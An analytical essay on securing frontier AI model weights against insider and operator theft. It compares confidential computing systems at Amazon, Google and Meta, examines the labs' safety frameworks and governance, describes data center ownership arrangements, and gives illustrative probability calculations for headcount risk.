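An administrator who controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and it stops the hypervisor from altering or rearranging that memory. The data's owner still needs to check that the protection is on and that the right software is running inside, and does so using attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the machine's hardware and software.

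Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, explains how a phone checks a server with an AMD processor before sending it any messages. A lab could use much the same process to decide whether to give a machine the key to its weights:

1. AMD builds a unique secret into each processor. The processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to produce a signing key, and AMD certifies that key.
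2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software that it loads first. That software checks the fingerprints of later components before running them, and compares the graphics chip's report with reference values from Nvidia.
3. The lab's key service sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the processor to sign a report containing the software's fingerprint and a digest that covers the public key and the random number.
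4. The key service traces the signature back to AMD's root key. It then checks that the fingerprints belong to approved software, that the firmware is recent enough and that the random number is the one it has just sent.
5. If everything matches, the key service uses the virtual machine's public key to encrypt the key to the weights. Only that virtual machine can open the result, so it decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

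If an administrator changed the measured software to save a copy of the weights, the software's fingerprint would change, and the key service would not send the key. The lab would no longer have to trust that administrator to leave the software alone. It would still have to trust AMD, Nvidia, the approved software and the people who approve software, any of whom could approve a program that copies the weights.

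### Three companies that shut out their own staff

Amazon, Google and Meta have all built systems meant to keep out the people who operate them. NCC Group, a British security consultancy, has reviewed at least one such system at each company. A second firm, Trail of Bits, audited Meta's system and describes the audit in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

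| System | What it protects | From whom | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro | Cloud customers' data | Amazon's staff | NCC Group, from interviews and documents |
| Google's Titanium enclaves | Cloud customers' programs and data during processing | Google's administrators and other tenants | A review of the encryption in one disk service |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users' data while Gemini processes it | Google's staff | NCC Group, excluding the AMD-based platform |
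| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp messages while an AI model processes them | Meta's staff, its suppliers and other users | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

Nitro, which a commenter cited in the dispute over Anthropic's providers, underlies all the virtual machines that Amazon has rented out since early 2018. It gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to the underlying server. Operators use a fixed set of commands, none of which can read customers' data, and Amazon logs every request. Nitro also has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits, unlike Google's production controls, which let one person open a shell in a lockout. Quotas restrict how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

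Amazon hired NCC Group to check seven claims about this design, including that no employee can log in to a host or put code on it directly. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC Group's report, concluded that the design supported all seven. They interviewed Amazon's engineers and read its documents but did no hands-on testing. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security.

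Redford and Kuan wrote that they could not confirm whether Amazon had built the system as designed, and they gave no assurance about later changes that Amazon might choose, or be forced, to make. In Amazon's announcement of the review, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori wrote that no operator could circumvent the controls. The review supports that statement as a description of the design, which is still useful to a customer, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried to break in and failed.

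Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves, which use separate memory and processor cores to block access by the customer's own operators. The customer can use attestation to check the software inside. A lab renting from Amazon could keep its encryption keys in an enclave so that neither Amazon's administrators nor its own could read them directly.

Google's Titanium architecture treats the chip package as the boundary of trust. Google assumes that someone could tamper with the circuit boards, connectors and cables outside the package. For cloud customers, Google combines this hardware with confidential computing.

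Private AI Compute extends the idea to Google's own AI products. It lets a phone send private data to a Gemini model too large to run on the phone. According to Google's *Private AI Compute* announcement, the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses it to summarise transcripts in more languages. The servers that receive and route requests run in enclaves on AMD processors, while Gemini runs on a "hardened TPU platform". *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a Google technical brief that Google DeepMind helped produce, describes this platform's security as comparable to that of an ordinary enclave. A server receives its secret key only after attestation. Nobody can open a shell on the machines, and Google says that its staff cannot see the data even in a "break glass" emergency.

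*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by NCC Group that took ten consultants 100 person-days. The consultants examined some components in detail but covered the TPU platform only as part of the overall architecture. For some claims, they had to rely on Google's own tools and explanations. They concluded that the system strongly protects users from malicious insiders, and that a rogue administrator should get no user data even after taking control of the hypervisors on many servers.

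Google as a whole could still get the data. The servers trust each other because Borg Prime, the central part of Google's scheduler, issues their credentials, and a service called Keystore protects the key that phones rely on. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false credential to an altered server, that server could copy users' data. Google's promise that the data is unavailable even to Google is therefore too strong. Anderson and colleagues consider this weakness unavoidable, because the chips have to compute on unencrypted data and Google designs the chips. Known methods of computing on encrypted data are far too slow for AI.

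This weakness matters less for model weights than for private messages. Google already owns Gemini, so Google DeepMind mainly needs protection from employees who act without the company's approval. NCC Group thought the design was good at stopping them. The design would help less against a senior executive who could order the teams behind Borg Prime and Keystore to cooperate, though the executive would have to involve more people than if one administrator could copy the weights.

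Meta's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Meta gave some of the checks to outside companies. Cloudflare keeps a log of fingerprints of the software and models Meta uses, and a phone will not connect to a server whose software is missing from the log. Fastly relays the phone's requests so Meta cannot see the internet address they came from. An insider who wanted to read a particular person's messages would have to get past these companies as well as Meta's own controls.

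NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the system in the first half of 2025, mostly reading its source code. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. They wrote that users must still trust Meta to put nothing malicious in the parts it doesn't publish and to guard its signing keys. Users must also trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

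Trail of Bits found 28 problems before the launch, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used such a setting to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, the signed attestation report contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one server and stole its keys could have reused its old report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

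Meta fixed both of these problems. Of the 28 problems in total, it resolved 16, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. The audit is good evidence that Meta takes the system seriously, but it also found that an insider could have defeated well-designed hardware protection through a small oversight in the surrounding software. Researchers with physical access to machines have also defeated some of these hardware protections.

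### Protecting weights during training

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have said publicly that it protects its training weights with systems like these. Google's brief and Meta's white paper concern finished models that answer users' requests. The copies of those models inside the protected systems are probably protected too, since Meta notes that Nvidia's technology guards models as well as user data on the chip. But a thief needs only one copy, and could look for it on an ordinary server or in a training checkpoint.

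Large training runs are harder to protect, partly because of the connections between chips. When NCC Group reviewed Private Processing, each model ran on a single graphics chip, so no data passed between chips. Nvidia's H100 chips, which Meta used, do not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection that joins several of them. Meta considers NVLink traffic difficult to intercept because the link is so fast and nobody sells equipment to tap it, and it is evaluating newer Nvidia chips that can encrypt the link. The lack of encryption matters much more for training, which depends on constant traffic among thousands of chips. Google's system encrypts the traffic between its protected servers, but Google's brief does not say whether this would work at the speed and scale of a training run.

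Training also has to keep data, including its checkpoints. Private AI Compute and Private Processing, by contrast, discard a user's data after answering the request, so an intruder who arrives later finds little. The lab can encrypt its checkpoints, but when a machine fails, its replacement needs the key quickly. An automatic key service could check the replacement by attestation before releasing the key, but the lab would then have to trust that service and everyone who could change its rules.

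Engineers often use crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory, to find out why it failed. Google turned off crash dumps for the main programs in Private AI Compute, and it removes user data from their logs. Doing the same for training would keep weights out of crash dumps, but it would also make failed runs harder to diagnose while thousands of expensive chips might be idle.

Research code is probably the hardest problem. Each time a researcher changes her fine-tuning program, its fingerprint changes, and somebody has to approve the new one before the key service will release the weights. The lab could avoid this by approving a general program that runs whatever code she gives it, but the attestation would then confirm only that the general program was genuine, not that her code was safe. Google would therefore still have to decide which experiments to exempt from code review, even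 with confidential computing.

The protective software needs maintenance as well. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities in Intel's version of confidential computing. Intel delayed their publication until February 2026, partly because each cloud provider needed several months to test and install the fixes. Customers also needed time to change which software versions they would accept. The assessment found that one vulnerability had not exposed any of Google's confidential computing customers, and it found no sign that anyone had exploited four others against them. A lab partway through a long training run might have to choose between interrupting it for an update and continuing with a known flaw.

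### An isolated renter and an unprotected owner

Suppose one lab rents machines that the operator cannot log in to, and another belongs to a company where 200 administrators can log in to the training cluster. If the rented system works as designed, the renter has fewer people to trust, even though it employs none of the operator's staff. It doesn't need to know how carefully the operator vets administrators who cannot reach the weights. Good isolation can therefore give a renter some of the benefit expected from common ownership.

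The renter still has to trust the operator as an organisation. Amazon could change Nitro's design, and a government might force it to. The renter also depends on the operator's technicians, who have physical access to the hardware, and on the systems that remain shared despite the isolation. The lab with 200 administrators does not have to fear a rival company at its parent's own sites, but any one of those administrators could steal the weights.

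Google and Meta control the schedulers and key services needed to protect their own training in this way, but they may have less incentive to do so. Cloud customers and WhatsApp users want assurance that the company cannot read their data, while no outsider is in a similar position to demand this for the company's own weights. Unless the parent company extends these barriers to training, its lab has to trust the administrators of the training machines much as a renter without isolation would.

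## What protection do the two companies promise, and who can check?

Google and Meta have both publicly promised to guard their own models' weights, though no customer can insist that they do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. Eleven of the policies, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, covered the security of weights. Under a typical policy, a company names dangerous abilities its models might develop, tests for them, and promises stronger protection for any model that has them.

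### Google's security levels

Google DeepMind (2025) first attached recommended security levels to dangerous abilities in February 2025. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), version 3.1, appeared in April. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions, and recommends a security level for each, using the numbers from RAND's scale.

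| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's examples of what this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Help people of modest means cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help greatly with major cyberattacks; manipulate people on a large scale | Level 2+ | Insider-risk teams, background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, incident response around the clock |
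| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | Level 3 | Preventing unilateral access, hardening infrastructure, stopping data from leaving |
| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 | Isolating the weights, better data center security |

Google created Level 2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. It previously recommended SL2 for these abilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the change because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

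Google mentions preventing unilateral access only at level 3, and better data center security only at level 4. It does not recommend either for a model solely because the model could help a terrorist build a weapon. Google's production controls already remove most unilateral access, and the company says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But if one researcher could copy such a model without anyone's approval, an outsider would struggle to show that Google had broken its promise.

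Google doesn't recommend stronger security for biological risks because the people who would gain most from a model's help with a weapon have modest resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to manage the kind of theft that RAND expects from crime syndicates. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. If an insider posted the weights online, anyone could use them, as happened when somebody posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects defenders to adapt and thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much.

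Levels that depend on a model's abilities are also hard to apply during training. Google assesses those abilities before it first releases a new model outside the company, and it typically checks later versions after a round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour. By then the cluster has held the weights for weeks. To allow for this, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels and applies some protections from the start of training. It also requires adequate security before it develops a dangerous model further or releases it. Even so, if a training run improved a model's abilities more than Google expected, the new model could have only the protection chosen for its predecessor during its first weeks.

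### Room for judgement

Google follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures RAND lists under them. This is reasonable, since a company with its own scheduler and security chips may have other ways to reach the same goals, but it makes the promise harder to check. An auditor could look for several of RAND's SL3 measures, such as approval by more than one person, whereas it is largely a matter of opinion whether a company's security is "generally aligned" with SL3, as Google puts it.

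Google can also accept less security than the framework recommends. Google DeepMind may treat a model's security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the dangers. It argues that higher security has limited benefit if equally capable models elsewhere are less secure, and that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

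How true that is depends on how poorly the other labs protect their models. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 19%. If one lab cut its own risk to 1%, the total would fall substantially, to about 11%. If the other lab's risk were 50%, the same cut would only reduce the total from 55% to just over 50%. The argument also doesn't apply to tampering. If someone corrupts Gemini's weights, the people who use Gemini are at risk regardless of how well rivals protect their own models.

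Google also writes that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with "insider misuse" for now. This refers to employees who might use a model to do harm, for example to plan a cyberattack. The claim does not extend to employees stealing weights, since Level 2+ adds measures against insiders. The two dangers overlap, however, because an employee who can run a model without its safeguards may not need to steal it.

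### Recommended levels and actual protection

A recommended level is a target, and Google does not state in the framework which level it has reached. It says that specialists test its security infrastructure by trying to break in (penetration testing), and that it makes improvements based on the results. It does not say who the specialists are or what they found.

Google's reports on individual models mostly address whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels, although it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests and met the alert threshold for cybersecurity. None of the recommended security levels therefore applied to it, and Google could have met its own criteria for releasing the model with almost any protection for the weights. Google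 had strong commercial reasons to protect them anyway, but those reasons do not commit it to any level of protection.

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Argon has therefore probably not crossed the threshold at which Google recommends level 3. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has sections on training the model, safeguards while it runs, monitoring after launch, controlling AI systems and trusted access, but none devoted to protecting the weights from theft.

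Outsiders have estimated security for the industry as a whole. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models that labs use internally, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, slightly higher than the SL5 Task Force director's estimate. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders. Both estimates group the leading companies together, so they can't be used to compare Google with a lab that rents its chips.

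### What Meta promised before Muse

Meta issued its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it still gave away the weights of its main models. METR quotes Meta's thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of several routes to catastrophe. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the danger. It would also restrict access to a few experts and guard against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. For a model at the next threshold down, "high", Meta would limit access to a core research team and again protect against theft.

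Meta's promises limit who may use a dangerous model, while Google's framework does so only in general terms. But Meta does not specify which attackers the protection should stop, and "commercially practicable" lets it decide that a measure is too expensive. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could also use the word "uniquely" to argue that its own model enabled nothing new.

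METR's comparison lists cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks as the dangers that Meta covers. The list does not include automated AI research, the ability for which Google recommends its strictest security. A model that could do the work of Meta's own researchers would be very valuable to a thief, but Meta's framework would require no extra protection for it unless it was also dangerous in one of the listed ways.

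The framework is better evidence of Meta's thinking in its open-weights period than of how the company protects Muse. Safety reports on the Muse models can help show how they are protected only if the reports cover more than what the models can do. For example, a test result showing that Muse gives poor advice on weapons doesn't show how many engineers can copy it. An outsider would need to know how many people can read the weights, whether any of them can act alone, and which sites hold copies.

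### Who can check a training cluster?

A lab that rents its machines can write inspections into the contract. It can ask for an independent auditor, prompt notice of break-ins, records of who entered the server rooms, and compensation if the provider fails to deliver. Large customers have the most leverage, though they may not use it well. Given what Anthropic pays SpaceX, it should be able to get answers to many questions.

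Google DeepMind can't sue Google or move its training to Amazon. Day to day, it may learn more about the machines than any customer could, because its staff can talk to the engineers who run them. But if those engineers refused a request, the dispute would go to managers responsible for both sides, and nobody would have to tell a court or outside auditor.

Outside auditors examine parts of both companies. Google hires them to certify its cloud services against general security standards such as ISO 27001, mainly to reassure customers. These audits probably cover some systems that Gemini's training also depends on, but they are audits of the services Google sells. Google's 2011 settlement and Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission also require outside assessors to review each company's privacy programme every two years. Those reviews concern users' data, so an assessor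 could approve Meta's programme without asking who can read Muse's weights.

Google also brings in outside specialists to test its models. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind did not name the groups but said they chose their own methods. They tested, among other things, whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and their results agreed with Google's own. The Argon report has sections on similar independent tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Such tests help establish which security level a model needs, but they can't establish whether the model is protected at that level, because the testers have no reason to visit the data center.

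Independent ratings have the same limit when they concentrate on testing. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is one indicator in a US non-profit's comparison of eight AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. It covers, for example, whether a company ran its final safety tests on the version of the model it released. A company could do very well on this indicator and still let hundreds of administrators read its training machines' memory.

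California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further and requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as METR notes. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This covers insiders and the period before release, when the weights are on the training cluster. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about complying with it.

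SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit of the data center. The state enforces the promises that a developer writes for itself, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks, so a technician who found a rack of training servers unlocked might not be protected.

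Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. Google signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Of all these rules, this requirement is the most directly relevant to the training cluster, but it does not specify what counts as adequate or give the public a right to see what a regulator learns.

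Google could invite more scrutiny. The GovAI review criticises Google's framework for promising to involve outside experts only "as needed", without explaining when Google would call on them or what it would show them. The review contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. On this point Anthropic, an independent lab, has promised more than the lab owned by a hyperscaler. However, reviewing Anthropic's reports is not the same as inspecting the data centres it rents.

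### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London lab tried to keep its technology out of Google's sole control. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had sought more autonomy for years and that Google had ended the talks. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they believed no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

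If the attempt had succeeded, DeepMind would presumably have gone on training on Google's chips, and Google's technicians would probably have had the same access as before. But a Google executive who wanted a copy of the weights might have had to ask a separate organisation, whose directors had a duty to consider more than Google's interests. This would have added an organisation to the trust footprint, but one with the authority to refuse. How much protection this gave would have depended on who held the encryption keys and who appointed the directors.

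Authority now lies with the parent company. The GovAI reviewer points out that version 3.1 of the framework refers to "Google", where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". If a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, releasing it outside the company requires approval from what Google DeepMind calls "the appropriate governance function". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. This is useful because an employee's misuse of a powerful model can be as dangerous as a customer's.

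The framework's section on governance is three sentences long. In it, Google says that it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, and that it has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating concerns. The section does not name a committee or an officer. As the GovAI reviewer notes, it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also doesn't explain who approves access to the weights, or whether Google DeepMind could refuse if Google's chief executive asked for them.

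Meta's lab has even less formal independence from the head of the company, because Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Other executives can advise him against copying a model or relaxing a security rule, and the law may sometimes forbid it, but nobody inside Meta could overrule him for long if he insisted.

### One management or two

A good argument for concentrating authority like this is that it can speed up repairs. Suppose a security team discovers that the baseboard management controllers in a training cluster will accept altered firmware. If one company runs both the lab and the cluster, a single executive can order the repair, take the machines out of service and accept the lost training time on the same day. A lab that rents its cluster has to persuade the provider, which may have other customers on the same hardware and no contractual duty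 to hurry. The lab and the provider may also disagree about who pays for the idle chips. A lab with four providers might have to negotiate with each of them.

Google's move to Level 2+ is modest evidence for this view. The company raised its recommendation for all three kinds of misuse seven months after publishing the previous version of its framework. It did not need a landlord's agreement to apply the new level at its own sites. The announcement does not show how quickly anything changed in the data centers, or whether Google already had the measures in place.

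A single management can weaken security just as quickly. The executive who can order the repair can also postpone it, for example because the training run has a week left and a competitor is about to release a better model. In the framework, Google repeatedly weighs higher security against the harm to innovation, and Google, which would bear that harm, also decides how much security is enough. An outside provider that wants to drop a contractual protection has to get the customer's consent or risk a claim for damages.

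A parent company could recreate some of that resistance by giving its head of security the power to stop a training run, or by hiring an outside auditor who reports directly to the board. Either arrangement would make it harder for one executive to waive the rules unnoticed, while keeping most of the speed that comes from having a single management. Google does not say, in its three sentences on governance, whether anyone at the company has such power.

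## Is the result smaller than the footprint of a lab that builds its own site?

An independent lab could avoid the landlord and the landlord's other customers by building a data center and running it with its own staff. In the best-documented recent case, however, a lab is building its own sites but leaving much of their operation to another company.

### Who runs the sites that labs build

In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York, which Fluidstack would custom build for Anthropic's own work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. The project was to create about 800 permanent jobs. Fluidstack (2025) put the average salary at nearly $144,000,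 so many of the jobs are probably for engineers and skilled technicians. Neither company said who would employ these workers or who would run the machines.

The arrangement is clearer at River Bend, a campus in Louisiana. Hut 8 (2025), an energy, data center and bitcoin mining company, announced in December that it would develop the site for Anthropic and that Fluidstack would operate the clusters. The first 245 megawatts are due by early 2027. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, Fluidstack is the tenant and Google guarantees its lease payments. Anthropic therefore neither owns the building nor rents it directly.

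Anthropic does buy some of the chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Broadcom would sell the company about 400,000 of Google's TPUs in finished racks, worth roughly $10 billion. Fluidstack would install, cable and test them, and provide "remote hands", technicians who do physical work on a customer's behalf. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which both started in cryptocurrency mining, would supply the buildings. Anthropic would rent another 600,000 TPUs from Google Cloud.

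The extent of Fluidstack's role is uncertain. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, writes that Fluidstack deploys and operates the accelerators, networks and storage, but he adds a question mark. If Fluidstack only provides remote hands, its staff can touch the machines but have no administrator accounts. If it operates the clusters, as Hut 8's announcement indicates, Anthropic has to trust Fluidstack's staff much as it trusts a cloud provider's.

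Building its own site can even increase the number of organisations a lab must trust. At River Bend, Anthropic has to trust Fluidstack and Hut 8, whereas a lab renting from Google in a Google-owned building mainly has to trust Google. IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts, and its list of the most urgent weaknesses to fix includes those for which several vendors share responsibility. For example, if a rack door has a sensor, Hut 8 might install the door, Fluidstack might open it for repairs and Anthropic might want the alarm records, so the three companies would have to agree on who responds to an alarm at night.

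The Information reports that Google has also guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for Fluidstack's TPU deployments. The guarantee doesn't let Google log in to Anthropic's machines. But if Fluidstack stopped paying its rent, Google, which owns a rival lab, would be paying for the building and might want a say in who ran it.

It is less clear whose staff hold the administrator accounts at any particular site in OpenAI's Stargate data center project. When OpenAI announced the project in January 2025, it took operational responsibility for the venture but named Oracle and Nvidia as partners in building and operating the computing system.

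### What happened to Colossus

Elon Musk's xAI came closer to running its own site, using Colossus 1 for its Grok models before SpaceX leased the data center to Anthropic. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the site's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok, and that Anthropic was using it for inference. SpaceX was therefore leasing out machines its own lab could spare.

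Colossus 1 still has a single user, but that user is no longer the lab that built the site. Colossus 2 may have two users. Tom's Hardware describes it as the site for xAI's most advanced training, and CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* reports that Anthropic is also due capacity in its expansion. There seems to be no public account of how SpaceX will separate the two labs' machines or management systems.

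Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* that Google is also a SpaceX customer, renting graphics chips for $920 million a month. It is unclear which site houses the chips or whether Google DeepMind uses them. If it does, it also has to trust a competitor's staff for that part of its work.

A site built for one lab can gain other users whenever its owner has chips to spare. The owner has a strong incentive to rent them out. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a cluster at four or five years, while the lease on a large data center typically lasts 15 years or more. An owner that leaves chips idle for a year loses a large part of their value. A lab that wants to keep its site to itself may have to accept that loss or sign a contract that forbids the operator from bringing in other users.

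### Four arrangements compared

The second column of this table describes Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack because they are the clearest current example of an independent lab's own site. The last column describes a campus such as Hyperion, not the capacity Meta rents.

| | Independent lab that rents | Independent lab with its own site | Google DeepMind | Meta on a campus it operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
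| Organisations with physical access | The provider, any landlord, and contractors | Fluidstack, a developer such as Hut 8, and contractors | Google, landlords at some sites, and contractors | Meta and contractors |
| Organisations with administrative access | The provider, and the lab on the machines it rents | The lab, and probably Fluidstack | Google | Meta |
| Other users of the control systems | The provider's other customers and its own products | None announced, unless Fluidstack manages several customers' sites together | Google's products and cloud customers, including rival labs | Meta's products, and perhaps paying customers in future |
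| Chip and firmware suppliers | Whichever the provider uses | Google, Broadcom and TSMC, for the TPUs | Google, Broadcom and TSMC | Nvidia, AMD and Google, with their manufacturers |
| Who can order access | The lab's executives, and the provider's over their own staff | The lab's executives, and Fluidstack's over their own staff | Google's and Alphabet's executives | Meta's executives, and ultimately Zuckerberg |
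| Outside verification | Whatever the contract allows, plus the provider's general audits | Whatever the contract with Fluidstack allows | General audits of cloud services; none known of the training clusters | Privacy assessments; none known of the training clusters |

Meta's own campus involves the fewest organisations, with slightly more at Google's own buildings and more still at Anthropic's sites. Anthropic's sites do better on sharing with other users, because nobody has announced that another lab or a consumer product will run there. That advantage could be smaller if Fluidstack manages all its customers' sites from one system, because an intruder who entered through another customer's site might then reach Anthropic's.

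Building its own site does little to change which chip suppliers a lab must trust. Anthropic's TPUs come from the same three companies as Google DeepMind's, and one of them, Google, is Anthropic's competitor. A lab that bought Nvidia's chips would avoid Google but would have to trust Nvidia's firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited leverage over AI hardware suppliers because there are so few suppliers. Anthropic can request changes to the TPU, and an order worth $10 billion probably means its requests are considered, but Google can decide what goes into the chip.

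The independent lab also still has the same protection as a renter against an improper order from the operator's executives, because a Fluidstack executive who had someone copy Claude would be stealing from a customer.

### How much headcount matters

The table counts organisations, but a thief needs a person with access. Invented odds can illustrate how quickly the risk grows with the number of such people. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance, over some period, of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, and that these chances are independent.

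Each person has a 0.999 chance of causing no trouble, so the chance that at least one of *n* people causes trouble is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 9.5% for 100 people and about 92% for 2,500 people, the middle of Habryka's rough range for Anthropic and its providers.

If nobody can copy the weights alone but any two people can do so together, a theft needs at least two compromised people. The earlier result also counted cases with exactly one, which have a probability of *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n*−1) because any of the *n* people could be the one compromised. Subtracting them leaves a risk of about 0.5% for 100 people and 71% for 2,500. Requiring two people cuts the small group's risk by a factor of about 20 but the large group's by less than a quarter, because so large a group would probably contain at least two compromised people anyway.

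The 71% figure assumes that any two of the 2,500 people could help each other, which a sensible approval system prevents. A network technician, for example, cannot usually approve a researcher's request to read a checkpoint. If the 2,500 worked in 250 teams of ten, and only a teammate could approve a request, the number of pairs who could help each other would fall from more than 3.1 million to 11,250. The chance that some team contained two compromised people would be about 1.1%. Google's rule that an approver must have authority over the particular request should have a similar effect, though its size depends on how many people have that authority.

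Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 would restrict the pairs further. At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights would have to be a "custodian", a member of the most heavily vetted group of staff. A usable pair would then have to include a compromised custodian, so with ten custodians and the same invented odds, the chance of such a pair could not exceed about 1%, however many other employees there were. The draft also includes NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties, so that a thief cannot count on an accomplice receiving the request.

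The relevant headcount is therefore the number of people whose access would let them copy the weights, alone or with an available partner. Under these odds, a company with 150,000 employees, 40 of whom could each copy the weights, would have a 4% chance of at least one failure, while a lab with 500 employees, 200 of whom could do so, would have an 18% chance. The 800 permanent jobs at Anthropic's planned sites are also a poor measure of the risk by themselves. If all 800 people could copy the weights unaided, the chance would be 55%, but many of them may maintain cooling equipment or guard the gate, and encryption may stop others.

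The assumption of independence makes the defender look safer than it is when the attacker is a state. RAND notes that recruiters can hide whom they work for and adapt their story to an employee's beliefs, for example by claiming to want more openness about AI. States can also train people to apply for sensitive jobs. An intelligence service that needs two accomplices will look for a second once it has the first, and will choose a pair that the approval rules allow. A flaw in the identity system could compromise every account at once. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

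### What a dedicated site can leave out

The strongest reason to build a separate site is that it can be simple. It does not have to run strangers' programs or move work around the world to save money, and its scheduler needs to serve only one lab. Attackers cannot use features that the lab leaves out, and nobody has to maintain them.

The main theme of RAND's SL3 is reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argued that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies similar thinking to research ideas, which are much smaller than weights and easier to carry away. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets among separate groups.

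Thiergart and colleagues describe what a very small trusted computing base might look like. They put all the systems that read the most valuable weights into a "weight enclave", a separate network inside a larger one that has no connection to the outside world. The enclave contains only the software it needs. Every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in the enclave, and researchers may not write and run code interactively there. Experiments written by AI models run in confined environments elsewhere on the larger network.

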